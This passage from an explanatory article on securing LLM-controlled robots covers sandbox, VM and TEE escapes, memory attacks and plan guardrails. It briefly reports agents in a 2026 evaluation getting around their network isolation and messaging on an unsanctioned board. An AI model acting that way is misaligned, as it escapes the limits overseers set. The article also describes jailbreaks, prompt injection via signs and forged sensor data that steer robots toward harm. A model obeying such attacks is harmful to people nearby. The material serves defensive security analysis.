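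KNOX has the same limit. Duddu and colleagues assume that the user is honest, the models are trustworthy, and an attacker can change only the outside content that the agent reads. If the user asks for something harmful and the planner produces a plan for it, the harmful steps go onto the approved list and every hash matches.

As with MuTRAP, attestation would pass a backdoored model that the manufacturer had approved. Hashing each request, as Jin and colleagues do, would let an investigator confirm later which words the model received, but the robot still wouldn't detect the trigger in time.

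## How can the isolation itself fail?

Isolation can fail because a builder left an opening or because the software or hardware that enforces it has a flaw. These failures differ from jailbreaks, which can leave the isolation intact.

### Openings that the builder leaves

Robot programs need access to cameras, graphics processors and motor buses. Running a container in privileged mode is a quick way to provide this access, but it also gives the container nearly all of root's powers and access to the host's devices. Narasimha counts privileged containers, shared host folders and shared host namespaces among the most direct routes from a hijacked container to the host. On a robot, a shared folder might contain ROS 2 keys or the motor software's start-up scripts. Sharing the motor bus with the planner's container would let the planner bypass the gateway.

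The software that connects devices to containers can also be faulty. In September 2024, NVIDIA patched a critical flaw in its Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to the graphics processor. The Taiwanese news site iThome wrote in February 2025 that Wiz, the security company that had reported the flaw, said the first patch was incomplete.

A protected system can easily be unsafe in use. Pirch and colleagues tested four general-purpose agents, and several of the protections failed against attackers with modest abilities. Running the agents securely also required detailed knowledge and careful configuration. One of the four, OpenClaw, had accumulated more than 100 recorded vulnerabilities in about six months.

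### One kernel under every container

In April 2026, researchers disclosed Copy Fail, a flaw that had been in the Linux kernel since 2017 and let an ordinary user account gain root. A researcher at the security company Theori had found it with AI-assisted analysis. In *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026), the University of Toronto told administrators to patch container hosts as soon as possible.

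According to UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026), the kernel's security team received the report on 23 March, the fix entered the kernel on 1 April, and public disclosure followed on 29 April, with a working exploit online within 24 hours. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) warned of the risk to cloud systems that run containers. A robot maker that shipped the fix immediately would have been four weeks ahead of the public exploit, but one that updates its firmware twice a year could have left its robots exposed for months.

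Attackers also exploit old flaws. In June 2026, iThome reported that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had warned of attacks using a Linux kernel flaw published four years earlier.

A strict seccomp filter helps if it blocks access to the part of the kernel that contains the flaw, but the builder has to choose the filter before anyone knows where the flaw is.

### Virtual machines on a Linux host

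A virtual machine gives the planner its own kernel, but the isolation can still depend on the host's kernel. Firecracker and many similar systems use KVM, a hypervisor built into Linux, so the host's Linux kernel is part of their trusted computing base.

Researchers published at least three escapes from such virtual machines in 2026. In June, *ITScape* (Kim, 2026) described one that affected KVM on Arm processors, the type in NVIDIA's Jetson boards. The escape let software in a virtual machine run commands on the host as root, and was the first publicly known exploit of its kind on Arm. A second escape, Zapscape, affected Intel and AMD processors. According to The Hacker News (2026), the attacker needed control of the virtual machine's kernel, and the host had to allow nested virtualization, which lets virtual machines run inside other virtual machines. A robot has little reason to allow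 nesting, so disabling it would be an easy precaution.

The third came out of a contest in August 2026, when the cloud company Vercel offered prizes totalling $1 million for breaking its sandbox. Yibelo (2026), in *PwnEscape*, reports that his team found a promising flaw within three days and eventually turned it into a full escape. The flaw was in the host's networking code, outside the hypervisor. Yibelo saw no configuration mistakes and considered the sandbox better protected than most. Guyot (2026), in *Alerte maximale dans le cloud*, gives the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10 and says that hosting companies had begun restarting their servers.

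Jailhouse and seL4 don't contain Linux's networking code, so an intruder who exploited a flaw in that code on a partitioned robot would still need a second flaw to get from the Linux partition to the motors.

A capable model may probe its own isolation without any outside attacker. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation got around their network isolation, and the evaluator METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board.

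### Bugs in the secure world

The main survey of TrustZone's failures, *Understanding the Prevailing Security Vulnerabilities in TrustZone-assisted TEE Systems* (Cerdeira, Santos and colleagues, 2020), examined 207 bug reports from 2013 to mid-2018. Of these, 124 had entries in the public vulnerability catalogue, and the researchers classed 53 as critical. Nearly all the critical ones were in Qualcomm's TEE, though the researchers caution that Qualcomm may have reported its flaws more diligently than other vendors.

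The two systems closest to today's robots, NVIDIA's own TEE and OP-TEE, had no catalogued flaws rated critical. NVIDIA's TEE had five rated "severe", the next category down. OP-TEE had only three catalogued flaws, none severe, but its source code and change history revealed 36 more bugs.

About two thirds of the implementation bugs came from software that failed to check its inputs or outputs properly. This is a particular concern for a program that guards the motors, because it has to accept a message from Linux every time the robot moves. If it mishandles a malformed speed command, the attacker could take over the program.

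The survey describes three other weaknesses that would matter on a robot:

- **Too much power for trusted programs.** Qualcomm's TEE let any trusted program access Linux's memory. An attacker with an ordinary Linux program could hijack a flawed trusted program and use it to take over the Linux kernel, so in this case the TEE made Linux less secure.
- **Drivers in the TEE's kernel.** OP-TEE ran its drivers there, so a bug in a motor-bus driver could have exposed the whole secure world. Its kernel and secure monitor together had about 210,000 lines of code, more than seven times as many as Ringmaster's operating system.
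- **Old versions that still pass the check.** On some devices, researchers replaced a patched trusted program with an older, flawed one. The TEE accepted it because the signature was still valid. A robot needs a version counter that Linux can't turn back.

Some of these problems have persisted since the survey. *ReZone* (2022) found few practical ways to protect the rest of a device once an attacker controls the TEE's operating system, and noted that the newer Armv9-A design raises some of the same concerns. *Building Trust for Smart Connected Devices* attributes the problems to closed code, missing protections, shared hardware and a lack of tools for auditing trusted programs. OP-TEE avoids the first of these because anyone can review its code.

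### Shared caches, clocks and buses

TrustZone's two worlds share the processor's caches. An attacker running code under Linux can't read the secure world's cached data, but can time memory accesses to work out which parts of the cache the secure world has used. Cerdeira and colleagues list several attacks that recovered complete 128-bit encryption keys this way, including one on a Raspberry Pi 2. Another attack extracted a private key from a phone through the branch predictor, the part of a processor that guesses which instruction comes next.

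A side-channel leak like this can't change a motor command by itself. A simple speed limit in the secure world contains no secret worth stealing. But if the secure world signs the commands for an arm on a network cable, an attacker who recovers the key can sign commands too. Habeeb and Chen exclude side channels from Ringmaster's guarantees.

Cloud planners have the same problem. According to a study described in Intel's *TDXRay* (2026), a malicious cloud host can infer sensitive data from confidential virtual machines by observing caches and timing. Intel replies that carefully written software inside the TEE can prevent this. Forough and colleagues list leaks during a language model's text generation among the open problems for TEEs.

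Other attacks cause errors in the secure world. These are more worrying for a motor guard because the error could be in the check itself. Cerdeira and colleagues describe one in which a malicious Linux driver pushed the processor's clock speed and voltage past their safe limits. The resulting errors exposed secret keys and let the attacker bypass checks on signed code. Limits built into the hardware would prevent this even if the attacker had root. Another attack, Rowhammer, changes stored data by repeatedly reading neighbouring memory. It is fairly easy to block by leaving the memory at the edge of the secure world empty.

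Devices that access memory directly can also cross the boundary. TrustZone marks each request on the chip's internal connections as secure or non-secure, and the hardware has to handle that mark correctly. Some chips include logic that the builder can reconfigure. Researchers demonstrated six attacks by making small malicious changes to such logic, and another team used this kind of logic to defeat secure boot. An SMMU can limit what these components reach if the builder sets it up before untrusted software runs.

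A much simpler mistake in Qualcomm's TEE let one trusted program read data from an SPI connection that another had opened. Neither program had exclusive use of the connection. SPI also commonly connects a robot's computer to its sensors.

### Attacks on a server's memory

In 2025, researchers demonstrated attacks that let someone with physical access to a server defeat its TEE with cheap equipment. Each attack used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and the memory.

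| Attack | Cost | Target | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Intel servers with DDR4 memory | A key that signs attestation reports |
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Intel and AMD servers | Access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Intel and AMD servers with newer DDR5 memory | An Intel attestation key, and signing keys from an AMD confidential virtual machine |

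SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* describes the first attack. KU Leuven describes the second, which its researchers developed with the University of Birmingham. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues built their interposer from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron, although earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000. They also needed control of the server's operating system, which a dishonest operator would have.

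These processors encrypt their memory in a way that lets an observer recognise repeated data. Chuang and colleagues used those repetitions to work out the keys. With the Intel key, they could sign reports for unprotected software. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running a language-model application outside any TEE. A household robot that verified its cloud planner through attestation would have accepted such a server and sent it pictures of the home.

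The manufacturers have not promised a fix. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that physical attacks are outside the scope of its protection and that AMD plans no mitigation. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also puts physical attacks out of scope. Intel (2025) adds that an optional integrity mode on newer processors offers some protection against attacks like Battering RAM. However, Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update cannot change the encryption on current processors. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel is moving from its older technology, SGX, to TDX, but the TEE.fail attack broke TDX's attestation as well.

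Excluding physical attacks is defensible for a data centre, where locks and guards keep most people away from the machines. Researchers at KU Leuven point out that maintenance staff and governments may still gain access. Some operators have responded by verifying a server's location or approving individual processors. A robot could require the same evidence before accepting a plan.

### A robot that its attacker can pick up

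Nobody guards a household robot, and its attacker may own it, repair it or be alone with it for an hour. A threat model that excludes physical access therefore leaves out some of the most likely attackers.

The server attacks don't transfer directly to a robot's chip. The researchers designed their interposers for plug-in memory modules, while a Jetson's memory is soldered in place, which makes an interposer harder to insert. But Cerdeira and colleagues note that TrustZone has no built-in memory encryption, so unless the chip maker has added it, anyone who taps the memory can read it without breaking any encryption. None of the three attacks targeted a robot's computer, so their prices are a poor guide to the cost of attacking one.

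The damage depends on what the robot contains. An owner who wants a faster arm can connect the motors to a different controller, and no TEE will prevent that. An attacker gains far more from a secret that also works on other robots, as happened with Shark's vacuums. The maker needs to give each robot its own key and have a way to cancel one key without disabling the rest.

The hardest case is when someone tampers with a robot and then returns it to use, perhaps in a hospital or through a second-hand sale. If that person has copied the key that signs the robot's attestation reports, those reports no longer prove anything. A dedicated security chip, with its own processor and memory, keeps the key out of main memory and makes it harder to copy. But the chip can't detect whether someone has also changed the wiring to the brakes.

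### When a second barrier helps

Narasimha addresses individual failures with defence in depth, which means placing several different barriers in an attacker's way. The benefit is smaller if the barriers can fail together.

Suppose that two barriers each have a 10% chance of failing in a year, a figure chosen only for illustration. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 10% of 10%, or 1%. Now suppose that both barriers rely on the same kernel:

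P(both fail) = c + (1 − c)q²

Here *c* is the chance that the kernel fails, which makes both barriers fail, and *q* is the chance that a given barrier fails on its own while the kernel holds. If *c* is 5% and each barrier's total risk stays at 10%, *q* is about 5.3%. The chance of losing both barriers is then also about 5.3%, about five times as high as it would be if they were independent.

A third barrier on the same kernel would reduce this only to about 5.0%, because it would not protect against a kernel failure. A third barrier that also failed 10% of the time, but independently of the other two, would reduce it to about 0.5%.

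The table applies this reasoning to a robot.

| Combination | What the barriers share | How one failure could affect both |
|---|---|---|
| A container and Landlock | The Linux kernel | A kernel flaw that the sandboxed code can reach |
| Planner and motor software in separate KVM virtual machines | The host's Linux kernel | An escape like PwnEscape gives the attacker the host, and with it the motor software |
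| A Linux sandbox and a motor check in TrustZone | The chip, including its caches and clock controls | A flawed trusted program that can also change Linux's memory |
| A Linux sandbox and a microcontroller beside the motors | Power, and often the route for software updates | A malicious update that both computers accept |

Partial independence still helps. Copy Fail would not have given an attacker control of a motor check in a properly configured secure world, even if the check ran on the same chip as the compromised software. The attacker would have needed to find a second flaw, and the maker might have noticed the first in the meantime.

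The microcontroller offers the most separation because it has its own processor, memory and code. It can keep enforcing a speed limit even after an intruder has taken over the whole main computer. To keep this separation, the manufacturer has to sign the microcontroller's updates with a different key and store that key separately. Otherwise, a single theft can let an attacker replace the software on both the microcontroller and the main computer.

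## What happens when a permitted command is harmful?

An attacker who escapes from a sandbox or takes over a TEE gains access that the robot's designer meant to withhold. But a robot can also injure someone while every barrier holds, because its planner can request a harmful movement through the proper channel. The argument has four steps:

1. Isolation decides which program may issue which command.
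2. A useful planner must be allowed to move the robot.
3. Whether a movement is harmful depends on the surroundings.
4. Isolation alone therefore cannot exclude harmful movements.

### Does the argument hold?

Some isolated systems do examine the content of a command. SCATE, for example, compares commands with fixed limits inside a TEE. But those limits are a simple guardrail, and the TEE would protect them just as well if they were badly chosen.

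A designer could also require a person to approve each movement the planner proposes before the robot makes it. Such approval makes sense for rare and dangerous actions, such as picking up a knife. But a robot that asked before every movement on the cup errand would save its owner no effort, and the owner would probably soon start approving requests without reading them.

Ma and colleagues argue that the same action can have very different results in different physical states, so checking it once before it starts isn't enough. For example, a laboratory robot can routinely pour bleach into a beaker, but if the beaker contains hydrochloric acid, the mixture releases chlorine gas. A list of permitted calls could only allow or forbid pouring in general. *LabGuard* (2026) turns written laboratory rules into monitors that block a transfer if it would mix the two chemicals.

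Some movements are harmless almost anywhere, and a small, soft and weak robot may be capable only of these. The conclusion applies only to robots that are strong, heavy or sharp enough to hurt someone, or that handle objects that are.

### How far narrower permissions help

Limits on speed, force, location and tools can remove much of the danger without any understanding of the scene, and they are easy to enforce beside the motors. But a limit that is safe for one task can be dangerous for another.

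*Experimental Safety Study on Soft-tissue Injury in Robotics* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues, 2011) tested what happens when a robot arm holds a sharp tool. In one test, the arm pushed a kitchen knife into a block of silicone at 0.25 metres a second, the speed an international standard then recommended for robots working near people. When the robot did not react to the collision, the blade went in 35 millimetres. An empty gripper moving at that speed would be unlikely to cause a serious injury.

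An earlier news report on the research, *Researchers study knife-wielding robots* (2010), describes tests on a leg of pork. Some of the wounds would have been deep enough to kill a person. When the researchers turned on a system that detected collisions through sensors in the robot arm's joints, the cuts were shallower or did not happen. Haddadin also tested this system on his own arm.

Force limits have a similar problem, because a sharp blade needs little force to cut skin. A limit low enough to protect a hand might also stop the robot from slicing a carrot. A zone that the gripper may not enter protects people outside the work area, but not someone who reaches in.

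Banning knives is the most effective of these limits, and the researchers had reservations about ever letting household robots use them. But the ban stops the robot from doing a useful task, and the robot could still spill boiling water. A compromise is to allow knives but set a much lower speed limit while the robot is holding one. This requires detecting what the robot is holding, and an attacker can forge that information if it comes from a camera. A signal from an electrical contact built into the tool holder would be harder to forge.

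### The confused deputy

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into misusing authority it legitimately holds. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a nearly true story about a company that sold time on shared computers.

The company's compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write usage statistics in its own folder, which also held the company's billing file. Customers could ask the compiler to save debugging information in a file of their choice. One customer, who did not have permission to access the billing file, gave the compiler that file's name. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that folder, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

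Hardy argued that the compiler acted with authority from two parties and had no way to keep the two separate. His solution was the capability, a token that both identifies a resource and grants access to it. The customer would have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, but did not have one.

A planner has its owner's permission to move the robot's arm, but it also reads signs, notes and labels that strangers may have written. If it follows a stranger's instruction on a poster, it uses the owner's authority to do what the stranger wants. A sandbox doesn't prevent this, because the planner uses only the calls that the sandbox permits.

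*AuthGuard-R*, the design with separate gates for the mission and for physical safety, addresses this by labelling each piece of information with its source. Text from the camera can report a closed corridor, but only an authorised person can change the destination. In 240 trials using the language models Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B, the planner followed an attacker's change to the mission 109 times, and the gate rejected all 109 resulting actions. The test involved no robot or simulator, so it shows only that the rules work on proposed actions. It did not test whether a robot can reliably identify the objects and places those actions refer to.

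Tying authority to its source has two limits. If the attacker owns the robot, there is no confusion over authority to prevent, because the planner is using the owner's authority as the owner wants. A signed mission can also cover a harmful movement if it has to permit a very similar one.

### A knife, a hand and five layers of protection

Suppose a kitchen robot arm is slicing a carrot while someone steadies the other end. The owner has authorised the task and the use of the knife. A jailbreak then causes the planner to request a slow movement a few centimetres to the left, where the person's hand is.

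| Layer | What it checks | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Whether the planner's code opens forbidden files, contacts other machines or makes forbidden system calls | Allow: the code only sends a request to the gateway |
| Gateway | Whether the function is on the list and its arguments are valid | Forward: `goto` is permitted and the arm can reach the position |
| ROS 2 policy | Whether the sender has a valid certificate and may use this action | Deliver: the credentials and permissions are in order |
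| Partition | Whether any program uses memory or devices outside its share | No violation: the message arrives through the shared memory set aside for it |
| TEE | Whether speed, force and position are within the stored limits | Send to the motors: the movement is slow and inside the work area |

Every layer makes the correct decision according to its own rules. Attestation would also succeed, since the attacker has not changed any software.

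A collision check might stop the movement if its map included the hand. But the knife has to touch the carrot to slice it, so the check must allow that contact. It would need to locate the boundary between the carrot and the fingers, and track it as the fingers move.

These layers still help in this example because without them the jailbroken planner could raise the speed limit, switch off the collision sensors or command the motors directly. They restrict the attacker to slow movements commanded through one channel, so the person has a chance to pull away and a guardrail can intervene in a single place.

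### The same arm with false camera images

Now suppose the planner is working properly, but an intruder has altered the camera images so that the hand looks like more carrot. The planner requests the same movement, and the five layers handle the command as before. A guardrail that relies on those images would also approve it.

Isolation may stop the forgery itself by keeping the intruder away from the camera's driver and topic. It doesn't help if the malicious code is already inside the program that publishes the images, as with the forged joint readings on the Franka arm.

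Camera images can be forged before they reach any of these defences. Li and colleagues describe an attack that intercepts camera data before the operating system processes it. Moving the camera driver into a TEE would not help against a device on the camera's cable, because the driver would still receive the false images. Nor would it help against a misleading object placed in front of the lens.

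A second type of sensor makes the attacker's job harder. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems*, consider an attacker who replaces a warehouse robot's camera feed to hide obstacles. Before the robot moves forward, their system checks its LiDAR, a laser sensor that measures distances, with a simple rule:

measured distance − requested distance ≥ safety margin

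If a wall is 0.8 metres away and the margin is 0.2 metres, the robot may move 0.5 metres but not 0.7. The check works even if the camera shows an empty corridor. It would be less useful for the arm with the knife, because a hand and a carrot can be at the same distance.

### How RoboGuard judges a plan

RoboGuard, the guardrail from *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, checks what a plan would do in the robot's current surroundings. The designer first gives it general rules, such as "do not harm others", and a list of the robot's functions. RoboGuard then works in two stages.

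In the first stage, a second language model reads a map of nearby objects and places. It considers how each rule applies to them and writes the result as a formula in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. For example, if the map contains a person, the model might write:

`G(!goto(person_1))`

`G` means "always" and `!` means "not", so the robot must never drive to that person. This model does not receive the user's instruction, so a jailbreak written for the planner can't reach it that way.

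The second stage, which uses no language model, translates the plan into the same notation and checks it against an automaton, a diagram of states that shows which sequences of actions satisfy the safety formula. If the plan passes, the robot carries it out unchanged. Otherwise, RoboGuard replaces it with behaviour that satisfies the formula.

The researchers tested seven harmful behaviours, including blocking an emergency exit, finding a weapon and colliding with a person. They wrote ten requests for each behaviour and tried all 70 in three types of simulated environment, for a total of 210 trials per attack. Both the planner and the guardrail used GPT-4o.

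| Attack | Unsafe plans without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed jailbreak template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared in advance | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, run against the guarded robot | – | 2.5% |
| The same, with access to the map | – | 2.9% |
| The same, with access to the guardrail's formulas | – | 3.8% |
| The same, with access to both | – | 5.2% |

RoboGuard cut the success rate of attacks from 92% to below 2.5%, but these attacks used prompts that RoboPAIR, an automated jailbreaking method, had prepared against an unguarded planner. An attacker who could study RoboGuard's internal workings got past it about twice as often. RoboGuard did not block any of the safe tasks.

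The team also tested the guardrail on a real Jackal robot. RoboPAIR produced a harmful plan for all 35 requests without the guardrail, but none got through with it. With so few requests, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 8%.

One of these requests told the robot to find a person and collide with them. At first there was nobody on the map, so RoboGuard had no relevant rule and allowed the robot to explore. Once the robot detected a person, RoboGuard added a rule and blocked the collision. This worked because the map was accurate. If an intruder had removed the person from the map, RoboGuard would have had no rule against the collision.

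RoboGuard can guarantee that a plan satisfies the formula, but not that the formula is right. In one set of tests, the success rate of attacks rose from 4.3% to 12.8% when the model wrote formulas without first reasoning about each rule. The researchers also note that temporal logic may not suit systems in which continuous movement is critical to safety. The arm with the knife is such a system, because an error of a few centimetres can cause an injury.

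### What later tests found

*Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026) retested RoboGuard on 70 attacks. Four succeeded, or seven when the attacker could study the guardrail's decisions. Every harmful plan that passed did so because of a faulty formula. In a separate example, the instruction was to leave an oven on with its door open. RoboGuard's model produced `G(!switchoff(oven))`, a safety rule that forbids turning the oven off and so requires the hazard to continue.

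Another test used 97 longer instructions, most of which mixed ordinary tasks with a harmful one. RoboGuard let nine attacks through and handled only 16 of the 97 instructions correctly. It evaluates the whole plan at once, so it often rejected the harmless parts along with the dangerous one.

Their own system, RuleGraph, divides an instruction into parts and removes the harmful ones. For each relevant safety rule, it writes and checks a separate plan, then gradually combines the plans until one satisfies every rule. No attack succeeded on either set, and RuleGraph handled 81 of the 97 mixed instructions correctly. It also completed all 40 instructions in a harmless set.

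These results are promising, but the team that built the system also designed the mixed instructions, and it tested plans rather than a physical robot. Zero successes in 70 attacks is also compatible with a true success rate of about 4%. RuleGraph makes many requests to a language model, compared with one for RoboGuard, so RuleGraph is better suited to checking a plan before the robot starts than to reacting when someone moves a hand.

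*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, a system that can authorise or reject an instruction, and can also ask for more information before deciding. For example, whether it is safe to "bring the hot coffee to my daughter" depends on the daughter's age. SafeGate instructs its model to report missing facts like this instead of assuming that they are safe.

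After SafeGate authorises a task, it writes a contract with conditions that must always hold, conditions to check before particular actions, and conditions that stop the robot immediately. The contract addresses Ma and colleagues' objection to one-off checks. When SafeGate identifies a hazard its library doesn't cover, it refuses to continue until someone adds a rule. That is safer than guessing, but a robot in a cluttered home might refuse often.

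### Checking the movement itself

Plan checks work with actions such as "go to the kitchen". Two other methods work with positions and speeds, so they can also check the output of a vision-language-action model (VLA).

Reachability analysis calculates every position that a robot could reach over the next few steps, allowing for errors in its movement. *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues, 2025) combines it with a GPT-4o planner. If any of these positions overlaps an obstacle, the system adjusts the plan. If it can't find a safe version in time, it returns to the last plan it found safe. A simulated TurtleBot3 had no collisions, and a small real car avoided obstacles using ten tracking cameras in the laboratory. Each check took between 0.04 and 0.22 seconds, depending on the number of obstacles and steps.

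A control barrier function instead corrects each command just before the robot carries it out. It uses a number *h* that is positive when the robot is at a safe distance, and enforces this condition:

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

If *h* is the distance in metres between the knife and a protected area around the hand, and *α* is 10, the knife may approach at up to 1 metre a second from 10 centimetres away, 0.2 metres a second from 2 centimetres, and zero at the edge of the area. The filter makes the smallest change to the original command that meets the condition, so it leaves a safe command unchanged.

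*VLSA* (2025) placed such a filter after a VLA. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) extended it to cover the gripper, wrist and forearm, and to track moving hazards. Runs with a collision fell from 65.6% to 27.3% in simulation, and from 11 of 16 to 3 of 16 on a real arm. The filter took at most 2.2 milliseconds in 99% of cases on an ordinary processor, which is fast enough for a VLA that sends 20 commands a second but not for a motor loop that runs 1,000 times a second.

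A collision rate of 27% is far too high for an arm with a knife. Some of the remaining risk comes from errors in estimating the hazard's position from camera images. The filter also guards against only one hazard, which a vision-language model selects at the start. If the model selects the glass on the counter, the filter does not protect the hand.

### What isolation gives a guardrail

A guardrail needs isolation as much as the planner does, for three reasons.

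The guardrail has to run outside the planner's process so that the planner cannot change it. To withstand an intruder with root access, it has to run in a trusted execution environment or on a microcontroller.

The guardrail also needs sensor data that an attacker on the planner's side can't alter. RoboGuard uses the same map as the planner, so one false entry can mislead both. A distance sensor connected directly to the guardrail's computer would give it an independent, if less detailed, view.

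Finally, the guardrail must control the only route to the motors. A gateway or a TEE with exclusive control of the motor bus can enforce this, although neither can detect whether a permitted command is harmful.

Separation can apply to the text a model receives as well as to memory. RoboGuard withholds the user's prompt from the model that writes its formulas. In RuleGraph, the planner explains why its plan is safe, but the model that judges the plan never sees this explanation, so a persuasive excuse can't influence it. An attacker may still be able to reach the guardrail's model through the description of the scene if the robot copies text from a sign into its map.

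### A small check or a large one?

*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes a conflict between fast geometric checks and slower ones that interpret the scene. Protecting a check worsens this conflict, because everything the check relies on becomes part of the trusted computing base. The last column of the table is an estimate based on the size of each program.

| Check | What it uses | Time per check | Could it run in a small TEE? |
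|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' distance rule | LiDAR distances | One comparison for each direction | Yes |
| Agarwal's filter | The position and shape of one object | Up to 2.2 ms in 99% of cases | The filter could, but not the vision models that choose and locate the object |
| Hafez and colleagues' reachability check | Obstacle positions and records of past movements | 40 to 220 ms | Possibly, though switching to the TEE would add to the delay |
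| RoboGuard | A map of the scene and general rules | One request to a large language model | Only the second stage |
| RuleGraph | A description of the scene and general rules | Many requests to a large language model | No |

A distance rule is small enough for an engineer to examine completely, but it would allow the robot to leave an oven on with its door open. Recognising that hazard may take a large model, which nobody can verify line by line. If the model runs in the cloud, its operator and the network connection also become part of the trusted computing base.

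RoboGuard's two-stage design suggests a way to combine a large model's assessment of the scene with enforcement inside a TEE. The model could run outside the TEE, or in a protected data centre, and send signed restrictions to the robot. A small program in the robot's secure world could then enforce them along with its own fixed limits. The restrictions would need to expire within seconds, because someone could walk in after the model examined the scene. If they expired or were wrong, the fixed limits on speed and contact force would still apply.

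The large model should only be able to add restrictions, never relax the fixed ones. A mistake by the model or a successful attack on it could then make the robot refuse harmless tasks, but couldn't raise the knife's speed limit. No team in these studies has tested this arrangement on a robot.

Extra checks also give an attacker more ways to stop the robot. *AuthGuard-R* cites research on attacks that keep a robot inactive with false but plausible warnings. An attacker's goal could be to stop a robot from delivering medicine.

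### When stopping is dangerous

Robot engineers often pair a capable but unproven controller with a simpler, verified one that takes over when something goes wrong. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) calls this runtime assurance. The approach works only if the simpler controller has a safe action available.

Many designs assume that the robot can stop. Hafez and colleagues' safety proof requires that the robot can brake within a known number of steps and then stay still indefinitely, and that obstacles don't move. Both of their test vehicles had wheels. Zhang and colleagues treat stopping and turning as inherently safe. That is reasonable for a small robot on a flat floor, but a robot that turns on the spot with a knife in its outstretched gripper swings the blade through the space around it.

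| Robot | What may happen if it simply stops | A better fallback | What has to keep working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot with a cup of tea | It blocks a doorway, or spills the tea by braking hard | Slow down gently and pull over | Wheels, brakes and a distance sensor |
| Arm with a knife | The blade stays against someone's skin | Back away along a path known to be clear, then brake | Motor controller and joint sensors |
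| Drone | It falls if the motors stop | Hover briefly, then land in a clear place | Motors, flight controller, position sensors and enough battery |
| Walking robot | It falls over, perhaps onto someone | Finish the step, then stand still or kneel | Balance controller, joint sensors and leg motors |

A watchdog that cuts the power when the planner misbehaves would make a drone or a walking robot fall. The fallback for these robots therefore needs nearly as much protection as normal operation. The flight or balance controller needs its own guaranteed processor time and sensors, in a partition or on a microcontroller that the planner can't disrupt.

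Sometimes no safe command exists. When Agarwal's filter can't find a movement that satisfies all its conditions, the current version carries out the original command and records the event. This keeps an experiment running, but it removes the protection in the most difficult situations. For a robot arm holding a knife, backing away would usually be better.

Hafez and colleagues' method suggests a way to avoid reaching that point. It approves only plans that end with the robot safely stopped, so the robot always has an earlier safe plan to return to. A drone could apply the same principle by accepting a new destination only if it could reach a clear landing place from every point on the route. The kitchen arm could refuse to begin a cut whenever something, such as a hand, blocked the path for withdrawing the knife.
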